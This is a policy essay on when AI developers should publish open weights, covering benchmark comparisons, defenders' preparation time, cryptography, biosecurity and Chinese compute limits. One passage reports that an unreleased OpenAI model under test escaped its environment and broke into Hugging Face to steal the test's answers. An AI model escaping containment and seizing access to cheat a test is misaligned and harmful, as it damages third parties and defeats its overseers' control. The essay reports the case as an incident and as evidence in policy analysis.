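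CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5. If no other open-weight model reached that level sooner, publishing GPT-5's weights at launch would have given OpenAI the most capable open-weight model for about eight months, and publishing them three months later would still have given it a five-month lead. Publishing at launch would also have removed GPT-5's safeguards eight months before anyone could download an equally capable model.

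Of these companies, xAI has waited the longest to release its models. Elon Musk said it would publish an older Grok once its successor was mature. In August 2025, the company released Grok 2.5, which Musk called its best model of the previous year. He promised Grok 3 in about six months, which would again have meant a lag of a year. When Grok 2.5 came out, developers could already download R1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss. In a May 2026 count of the most downloaded American models in seven size classes, none came from xAI.

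Google keeps its flagship Gemini models closed and publishes a separate family of smaller ones, Gemma, many of which run on a single processor. Gemma has never competed with the largest Chinese models, but Google still had nearly twice as many Hugging Face downloads as Meta in 2026.

Mistral offered Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, through its API on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 October. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, says the company set aside the three weeks for testing with developers, security experts and government authorities. Mistral also kept training the model during the delay, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large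 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral called it the best open model built in the West and pitched it to businesses afraid of losing access to closed AI.

Amazon published Ergo's weights on launch day, so delay cannot explain its position. The Rundown AI welcomed the model in *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) as a new option for businesses, with trade-offs in performance and licensing. Amazon has a commercial reason to release the weights. Ergo runs best on chips that Amazon designs, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), so each company that adopts it is a potential customer for Amazon's hardware.

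### What earlier publication would have changed

Alongside Ergo, Amazon (2026) published a comparison of 13 models on 12 tests. The table shows three of the tests. The first uses software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, and Amazon kept those tasks out of Ergo's training data.

| Model | Weights | Amazon's software tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | AutomationBench-AA (office work) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
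| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 85 | 65 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 81 | 58 | 69 |
| Ergo | Open, American | 65 | 46 | 70 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open, Chinese | 59 | 63 | 73 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, previous generation | 55 | 13 | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open, Chinese | 44 | 37 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed, previous generation | 41 | 21 | 46 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open, French | 39 | 30 | 58 |
| Muse Spark Open | Open, American | 28 | 5 | 50 |

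Amazon competes with every other company in the table, and it may have trained Ergo for work like its own, even though it left the test tasks out of the training. Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of the nine public ones. The comparisons among the other models are more trustworthy, since Amazon had less reason to favour one over another.

Meta and Mistral would probably have trailed rival open models even if they had released their weights without delay. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored below Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on all 12 tests, and Mistral Large 4 scored below it on 11. GLM-5.3 had been out since about the end of August, so Mistral would still have trailed it if it had published on 6 October, with a model that had three weeks' less training. Meta could have published Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August, before GLM-5.3 came out, but Kimi K3's weights were already public,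 and Lambert had ranked the previous Muse Spark well below K3.

Among closed models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on 10 of the 12 tests, and OpenAI's Astra beat it on seven. If either company published these weights today, it would take the lead in much of the open field. Their previous models would not, since GPT-5.5, launched in April 2026, lost to Kimi on all 12 tests and Opus 4.8 lost on 11. Publishing each flagship when its successor arrived, a policy much like xAI's, would not have put an American model in the lead among open-weight models in December 2026.

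The argument that delay hands the open ecosystem to others is right about the two companies with the most to give away, provided they wait longer than their rivals need to catch up. It is largely wrong about Meta since the summer of 2026 and about Mistral, and it doesn't apply to Amazon. Not all of the famous closed developers could have led the open ecosystem, either. In Lambert's rough ranking of July 2026, Google's best model came seventh, below three models from Moonshot, SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI) and Z.ai.

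### Leading the open field from behind the frontier

A Western developer could publish the best open-weight model while keeping its own best model closed. On Amazon's software tasks, Ergo leads the open models with 65 points, while Opus 5.5 has 85. OpenAI or Anthropic could train and publish a separate model that scored around 70 and still keep its closed products more than ten points ahead. OpenAI did roughly this with gpt-oss, although it aimed lower.

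If Chinese developers publish a better open model every three or four months, a release like gpt-oss, which is weaker than the best closed models, leads only briefly. To stay ahead, its developer has to keep releasing new open models, which takes computing power and staff that it could use for its closed ones. It might also lose paying customers to its own free models.

Releasing a leading open model also adds safety risk, unless it leads only in harmless skills such as handling invoices and is no better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. Moonshot tried to separate the two kinds of skill with K3.1 Pro. A developer that cannot do this has to choose between leading the open ecosystem and keeping marginal risk low.

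### Why builders chose Chinese models

Model strength is only one explanation for the shift to Chinese base models, and it fits some of the evidence poorly. Moonshot's strong models have attracted few downloads compared with Qwen. Alibaba has the largest open ecosystem, yet Lambert points out that it historically kept its largest models closed and sold access to them through its cloud business. Critics blame Western companies for the same practice. Alibaba changed course only in July 2026, when it promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8.

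Users may consider whether a model is open before they consider how strong it is. Meinhardt and colleagues put openness near the top of the factors that decide which model people use, alongside performance on the relevant tasks. A company that has to run its model in-house will compare Qwen with Llama or Gemma and ignore Claude, however good it is.

Price is the most common explanation. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* estimates that Chinese models offer about 90% of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost. In a joint investigation (2026), the House select committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor programming tool, and concluded that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption. Eleven days before Ergo came out, they found no competitive American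 open-weight model at the price and performance that customers wanted.

Low prices explain why a customer would leave a closed American model for an open-weight Chinese one better than they explain the choice between two open-weight models, since both are free to download and any host can compete to run them cheaply. Amazon calculated that a software task cost $1.41 with Ergo and $1.58 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a difference hardly large enough to decide the choice. Price also depends partly on the release lag. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, hosting companies would undercut Anthropic's own price, though a very large model would remain expensive to run.

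Licences once favoured Chinese models more clearly than they do now. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 came with permissive licences, whereas Meta's and Mistral's largest recent models come under the companies' own licences, and Meta's includes limited commercial terms. But OpenAI released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and Meta did the same with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face welcomed in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The House committees found that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company can loosen its licence without releasing its models any earlier, so restrictive terms are not an argument against delaying release.

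Model size best explains the download figures, because people mostly download small models and Qwen has many popular ones. Small models are far from the frontier and carry little of the risk that leads developers to delay release. A Western company could publish a full range of them every few months while waiting much longer to release its flagship's weights, and Google already does something close to this.

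Release frequency probably matters too, because a builder who expects regular upgrades has a reason to learn one family's tools and stay with it. Moonshot published six notable models between July 2025 and November 2026, while Meta let 16 months pass between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer. But Moonshot's frequent releases did not bring it many downloads, so frequency seems to help mainly when a family also comes in a range of convenient sizes.

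How much each of these explanations matters depends on how the model is used. Qwen's popularity as a base model owes much to its small model sizes, permissive licences and steady releases. Model strength matters more on OpenRouter, where Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second in spending on programming. The premise that builders choose the strongest open model is roughly right for demanding work on rented servers, but not for most downloads.

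The timing is also evidence against a Western lag as the main cause. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their flagships closed both in 2024, when American models led in downloads, and in 2025, when Chinese models overtook them, so that policy cannot explain the change by itself. Over the same period, Chinese open models improved quickly, while Llama 4, which Meta published without a lag, disappointed. An open frontier release from OpenAI in early 2025 might have prevented the shift, and the success of gpt-oss suggests that many developers would have welcomed one. But that would mean only that OpenAI passed up a chance to preserve America's lead, not that it caused the loss.

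### How much influence a base model gives

The House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment. American carriers kept buying it after a warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees expect AI models to be harder to trace because anyone can adapt and rename them, and they say replacing one can take months. They also cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

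The comparison with network equipment works better for hosted Chinese services than for downloaded weights. A network operator needs spare parts and software updates from its supplier, whereas saved weights need neither. Open weights still carry a risk of hidden behaviour, but that is a security problem and would justify avoiding a suspicious model even if few people used it.

Llama is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether base models give their developer lasting influence. Many Chinese companies started out on it, and developers around the world learned Meta's tools. Yet within two years most of those companies had their own models, and Qwen had passed Llama in downloads. Lin and Wu remark that Meta also lacked a clear way to make money from models that people could download free. The precedent suggests that China's lead could disappear just as fast, and that a Western developer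 that waits this year can still return next year with a better model.

However, Llama may be too encouraging a precedent. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which attracts more users. If the loop is strong, an early lead is worth more in 2026 than in 2023, because far more companies now use AI in their daily operations. Nobody seems to have measured how much feedback developers receive from people running private copies. It could be quite small, since developers cannot see those users' prompts, although they can study published derivative models.

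Commercial influence is easiest to see when open weights lead customers to a company's other products. Amazon has chips and cloud services, and Alibaba has a cloud business. Hsu warns that China is trying to connect its open models to a full set of tools built around Huawei and other Chinese processors. If developers abroad adopted the whole set, leaving it would be much harder than swapping one model for another. The size of this effect depends on whether they buy the processors, and download counts do not measure that.

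Developers often learn techniques from research papers rather than from released weights. Lambert traces one method for handling long texts, used in Kimi K3, to ideas that academics published in late 2024. Alibaba adopted a related design for Qwen, and Nvidia's recent Nemotron models use similar hybrid designs. An American company can influence how others build models by publishing its methods while holding back the weights, though that would also help rivals catch up.

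Political influence is harder to establish. Chinese models repeat some official Chinese positions, mostly when people ask in Chinese, and builders can remove much of this with further training. A government may also earn goodwill by giving useful models away. Washington would have preferred that Singapore's national programme not build on Qwen, but nothing so far shows that the choice has given Beijing a say in Singapore's decisions.

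### What rivals would do with the weights

Publishing sooner would give Chinese developers the same weights as everyone else. They could fine-tune an American flagship, add their own improvements and release the result, perhaps within weeks. Skipping the most expensive part of training would considerably help companies with much less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic. Building on the American weights would also shorten R, so the American developer would lead the open field for less time than the original R − L.

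Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and does not mind. He thinks it would be good if foreign companies adopted its core principles. This fits the argument that delay cedes the open ecosystem to others, since if a country gains influence when others build on its models, it should welcome rivals doing so.

The opposite worry, that American weights would mainly strengthen China, seems to conflict with the fear of Qwen. If a Chinese company gets a free advantage by building on Muse Spark, then an American company gets one by building on Qwen, and the United States should welcome Alibaba's releases. One can resolve the conflict by considering how advanced the weights are. Qwen's weights give OpenAI little that it lacks, whereas Opus 5.5's would give Moonshot abilities that it might otherwise need months to develop. That distinction supports publishing weights that are only slightly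 better than the best Chinese ones, and keeping frontier weights closed until rivals get close.

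## What defenders gain from a few months

Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If nobody prepares during those months, a delay only postpones the harm. Software companies can repair many flaws in that time, but replacing the internet's cryptography and building some defences against engineered diseases take years.

### The preparation period

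AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders can see what the best closed models can do and act on it before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more work on adapting society to AI, as a complement to changing what AI systems can do.

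Toner argues that training the world's best model costs more each year, but that matching a given level of ability rapidly gets cheaper once someone has reached it. A government that wants to know who is building the most advanced AI can watch a small number of huge computing clusters. Keeping everyone from ever having a model that could help a novice attack the power grid is much harder, because a couple of years after the first such model is built, one may run on a gaming computer. Toner thinks permanent restrictions would have to become ever more invasive and would still fail, so society should use the time before such models spread to make itself harder to harm.

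Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for some months or years before equivalent weights come out, because this gives defenders more time to prepare. Better forecasting also lengthens this buffer, since defenders can start once they know a dangerous ability is coming. Forecasting still helps when rivals publish immediately, whereas a developer's own delay stops protecting anyone once a rival publishes equivalent weights. Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough, since someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

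AISI's argument assumes that defenders have access to the most capable closed systems. A common objection is that defenders gain little from a model they cannot use. Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that unequal access to models is already making it harder to secure software.

This is more serious for some defences than for others. Many of Toner's examples need no AI, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure or planning how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack. Finding hidden flaws in software does take a strong model, but the main people who need it are those who maintain the software, since their fixes protect everyone who installs them. The model's developer can give them access through its own servers while keeping the weights private.

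### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 but did not offer to the public. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73% of the expert-level hacking challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

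Anthropic gave access to named partners and more than 40 other organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, focusing on sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the project's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

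Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and there the repairs fell far behind the discoveries.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Found to be genuine | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
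| Patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that nobody had checked, because a few maintainers preferred to receive reports directly. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that almost none of the flaws had been patched, complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without details, and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Withholding the details is reasonable, since describing unpatched flaws would help attackers. The industry's convention is to keep a new flaw secret for 90 days, and for many of these flaws that period had not ended. The count of patched flaws was also taken only about a third of the way between the model's announcement and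 the planned publication of GLM-5.3's weights, so it doesn't show how many flaws maintainers fixed in time.

Schneier's doubt about the model itself is harder to settle. AISI's results show the model was better at long attacks, but not necessarily at finding flaws. Anthropic says models that are already generally available can also find large numbers of flaws, and that businesses had used one of them, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 in three weeks. Some of the repairs credited to Glasswing would therefore probably have happened without it.

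By September, Schneier was more optimistic about AI and defence in general. Microsoft fixed about 570 flaws in its July update, 620 in August and 972 in September, each a record. In *Microsoft's Patching*, Schneier (2026) attributes these records to AI and calls them a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. The totals don't show how many of these flaws Mythos Preview found.

Meanwhile, open-weight models were catching up. In July, Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, not very far from Mythos Preview's result in April. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3 at the end of August. That model came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Microsoft's largest batch of fixes arrived about two weeks after the planned release date. Defenders were still speeding up when their time to prepare for openly available exploit-building models ended, so they could have used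 more of it. Anthropic could not have given them more time by withholding its own weights for longer, because Z.ai's release ended the preparation period. But if Anthropic had published the weights on 7 April, attackers would have had Mythos Preview on the same day as Mozilla and Cloudflare.

### From a published fix to a protected user

A fix protects only the people who install it. In 2025 companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws, up from 32 the year before, according to a Verizon report cited in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit (Poireault, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, 2026).

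If the patch takes two weeks to write, these medians suggest that half of the repairs will be in place roughly two to three and a half months after a flaw is reported. The other half will take longer. A four-month lead is enough time to complete the first half if defenders find the flaw in the first weeks, but not if they find it in month three. Attackers can be much faster. A researcher at the security firm Dream told Axios that one attacker built a working exploit for a critical flaw within nine hours of its disclosure.

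Hospitals and utilities are slower still, because most of them cannot modify the products they have bought. RSA Conference describes a component, libIEC61850, whose developers took 76 days to put a publicly available fix into an official release. Manufacturers that use the component then have to build and test their own updates, and operators have to wait for a maintenance window or even a site visit. Anthropic's researchers also consider industrial control systems and medical devices among the most exposed to exploits that AI builds quickly, according to The Decoder.

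Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI demonstrated this risk in October 2026 by using GLM-5.3 to turn newly published Firefox fixes into working attacks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that similar attempts against Chrome failed and that no provider's safeguards interrupted the work. This was a controlled experiment, so it is not evidence that criminals are doing the same, and the paper makes no claim about whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall.

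The experiment shows a limit to what a preparation period can achieve. Mozilla had removed hundreds of old flaws with help from Mythos Preview, but every later fix could still expose users until they received it. A longer delay would not have solved this. Mozilla and Google can reduce the risk by changing how they work, and both now update their browsers every week. Ament and colleagues also recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Such changes protect users against flaws that nobody has found yet, so making them may be a better use of a few months than clearing a backlog of bugs.

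### Cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered ways to weaken some of the encryption and related methods on which internet security relies. Because the problem lies in the mathematics itself, the remedy is to replace the algorithms. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

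Moving to those standards is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI know the weaknesses and have strong reasons to hurry, yet they expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027. They had previously expected this to take several more years. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Google is aiming for 2029 and that an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for US federal systems from 2035 to 2030.

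Some of the damage may be impossible to prevent even by 2030. The National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, and that some of the equipment organisations are buying today may not be possible to secure, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Changing the algorithm won't protect messages that adversaries have already stored, which they can try to read years later.

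The new algorithms may eventually need replacing too. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Otto reports that the research poses no practical danger but has left the company "somewhat less confident" in those standards over the long run. Organisations therefore need systems that let them replace the cryptography again, and building such systems takes longer than switching algorithms once.

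Nobody has published a figure for how long open-weight models take to catch up in this kind of mathematical research, and the models that made the discoveries are not yet public. Suppose those models launch soon and open-weight developers match them nine months later, the upper end of the range for general ability. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have finished their migration by then, but most government systems would not have been moved. Any plausible release lag is too short to migrate every system, but it lets organisations move their most important ones first, as the two companies plan to do.

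Keeping such a discovery secret also takes more than withholding the model's weights. Anyone who learned the method could use it without the model, and other researchers know from the announcement that there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that research also happens outside American laboratories, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. How long the delay will last is therefore uncertain, which is a reason to start replacing systems at once.

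### Biological countermeasures

The defences Toner lists against engineered diseases vary a lot in how long they take. A government can stockpile masks fairly quickly if factories have capacity. Screening orders for synthetic DNA requires rules that cover enough suppliers, and a better system for detecting outbreaks needs laboratories and trained staff. Vaccines and drugs take longest. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were exceptionally fast, took just under eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. Toner also suggests investing in approaches that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine or broad-spectrum antivirals, which scientists have pursued for decades.

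Even eleven months is longer than any recent estimate of the cyber lag, and the lag in biology is unknown but may be very short. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, and OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss that year pointed to a short lag. A developer that delays a release for biosecurity should therefore not count on a new vaccine arriving before the capability is public. It could more realistically hope for wider DNA screening or larger stockpiles, but only if a government has decided to pay for them.

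| Defence | Time needed | Catch-up time of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a patch for a serious open-source flaw | About two weeks on average (Anthropic) | 4–7 months |
| Installing patches in companies | Median of 43 days for critical flaws (Axios), 87 for exploited ones (Poireault) | 4–7 months |
| Updating hospital and utility equipment | 76 days in one case before an official release existed (RSA Conference) | 4–7 months |
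| Replacing cryptography | Until early to mid-2027 for Anthropic and OpenAI, 2029 for Google, 2030 for US federal systems (Otto) | Not measured |
| Developing a vaccine | Just under 11 months for COVID-19, usually years | Not measured |

A delay helps even in the cases in the table where defenders can't finish in time. Suppose defenders protect systems at a steady rate and need T months to protect them all, while attackers get the capability after R months. If R is shorter than T, a share of 1 − R/T is still exposed at that point, and one more month of delay would spare each of those systems a month of danger. If R is 5 and T is 40, which is roughly the number of months left until a deadline in 2030, the share is 88%. If T is instead 3, a plausible figure for patching flaws that defenders already know about, the share is zero.

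An extra month helps slow defences more than fast ones, as long as no rival has published and defenders keep working. The same is true of a vaccine, which protects nobody until it is ready, so each month the release is delayed shortens everyone's dangerous period by a month. This doesn't hold if organisations put off the work until just before a deadline, because they are then as exposed after five months as they were at the start.

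### Which models attackers and defenders have used

There is little public evidence about which models real attackers use. The Dream researcher's account of the nine-hour exploit doesn't name a model. Victims see an attacker's commands but usually not the software that produced them. Nobody can monitor private copies of open-weight models, so a lack of reports of attackers using them is weak evidence that attackers avoid them.

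The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to identify the model behind an attack. Fortune (2026) described it as apparently among the first real autonomous AI attacks. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI admitted the model was its own. According to Willison, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without its usual safeguards when the model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) has since asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess how its models behaved.

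A release lag could not have prevented this attack, because the models were closed and unavailable to the public. The attack still worried people who follow open-weight releases. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) writes that many expected worse once open-weight models reached the same level. He estimates that those models are three to six months behind.

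Hugging Face's defenders used an open-weight model to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They first tried leading closed models, but those models' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence was full of real attack commands. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes the company's complaint that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" while its own investigators were blocked. The defenders completed the analysis on their own servers with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public for a month.

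This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders, but not that defenders need frontier weights on launch day. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber and was good enough for the job. The closed models failed because of their safeguards, which a developer can relax for people it trusts. Anthropic had already started a programme that lets approved security professionals work without some safeguards. A Western developer that wants to withhold its weights can make the delay more useful by approving such people before an emergency.

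Defenders approved to use a closed model would still have a reason to prefer a private copy, because investigating with a closed model means sending the attacker's data, possibly including stolen passwords, to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, according to SC Media. Within days of OpenAI's admission, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Many of them also signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Perrigo reports that OpenAI and Google added their names later, and that Anthropic did not sign.

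## Whether limited computing power will widen the gap

Delaying a model's open release offers protection only until a rival publishes an equally capable model. Most of the likely rivals are Chinese companies, which have far less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic. If the shortage slows them, a delay of the same length will offer protection for longer in 2028 than it did in 2026. So far Chinese developers have trailed by several months without clearly falling further behind, and forecasters disagree about whether they can continue to do so.

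### Why fewer chips should slow a developer down

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A company with a tenth of the compute has to train smaller models or train them for less time, and it has to run fewer experiments. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and some ideas can be shown to work only at large scale, so a company that cannot test at that scale may never discover them.

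Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures, also takes a lot of compute, but the shortage has been less of an obstacle here than one might expect. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as Kimi K3 and gave it substantially more reinforcement learning. Moonshot launched it about three months after K3, so the company must have found the extra compute quickly.

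Serving customers also takes chips. In a July essay for Interconnects, Nathan Lambert wrote that Chinese developers had long had fewer users to serve, which left a larger share of their chips for training. K3 was popular enough to change that for Moonshot, which had to pause new subscriptions. Publishing the weights eases this problem, because other companies can then serve the model on their own chips.

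The shortage of computing power may matter more in future. Epoch AI points out that leading companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. In April 2026 it thought this advantage was at most noticeable, but expected it to grow within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

### Counting the chips

The most detailed evidence comes from a single Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to identify the type, size and number of cooling units. From these they estimated how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much electricity the servers could use. Coloured ghost images over some of the fans showed that they were turning, so those buildings were in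 operation. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were probably inside.

The estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together they have as much computing power as about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a common unit, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much compute as the central estimate and about eight times as much as the top of the interval.

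Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in February 2028, 1.7 times its level of August 2026. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which would make it six times larger over the same 18 months. Horinger's share of the world total would therefore shrink by about 70%. Horinger alone is a poor guide to China's share, though, since Chinese companies are also building elsewhere.

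Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so Huawei's total would be 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that supply a processor with data. About 430,000 of its 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Another 750,000 use slower memory that suits the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the prompt, so half of Huawei's output is better for serving customers than for training. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028.

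The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips looks smaller per dollar. If Huawei's best 2026 chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch assumes, then per dollar Nvidia's equivalent does roughly 3.4 times as much calculation and can move about the same amount of data. But Nvidia's software is more mature, so its chips probably achieve more of their theoretical performance. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) consider Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

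CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* is even more pessimistic about Huawei. It claims that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would still leave the company with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, according to which a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's entire 2026 output.

China is less short of buildings and electricity than of chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States. The Chinese government has also drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centres, in which 80% of the chips would be made in China. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warns that limited domestic chip production could make the 2028 timeline hard to meet.

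### Foreign chips and what Chinese developers say

Estimates based on Huawei alone overstate the shortage, because Chinese developers also use foreign chips. CFR calculated that if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so those exports would provide more than three times as much compute as Huawei's output for the year. A US export decision could therefore change the compute gap faster than Huawei's planned production.

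Chinese companies can also rent American chips in the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that no rule caps how much a customer may rent, even of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. Cloud providers don't publish how much their Chinese customers use, and nobody can reliably count smuggled chips. Lambert has heard that Chinese developers get meaningful amounts of training compute by evading export controls, but concedes that outsiders can measure very little of this.

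Chinese developers themselves describe limited computing power as a real constraint. Epoch quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that the gap with American AI may be "actually widening". *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (eWeek, January 2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were tempering expectations of overtaking the United States. When Lambert joked to Moonshot's researchers that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-equivalents, they were shocked. Companies that want state support have a reason to complain about shortages, but that motive seems unlikely to explain the researchers' shock.

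Others say they can already manage without Nvidia. Z.ai has reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips, switched part of it on, and now runs several clusters of 10,000 chips (James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). Ten such clusters of Huawei 910Cs would roughly equal Horinger. Cottier and Bye searched for large Chinese sites and named only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, neither of them Z.ai's. Either little of Z.ai's gigawatt is running or their search missed the site.

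The delivery company Meituan says it no longer needs foreign chips even for pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of training, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* says Meituan claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors, and examines whether that is technically plausible. If it is, Chinese chips are good enough for large training runs, but they would still be scarce. In September, Huawei shelved the worldwide launch of its AI chips because it could not meet demand in China, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

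An older report, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, found that Huawei's chips had delayed the training of a DeepSeek model and that DeepSeek still served most of its users on Western hardware. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least a few more years, mainly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Z.ai's case doesn't contradict this, because the company is on an American blacklist and cannot simply choose Nvidia.

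### Why a tenfold shortage may cost only months

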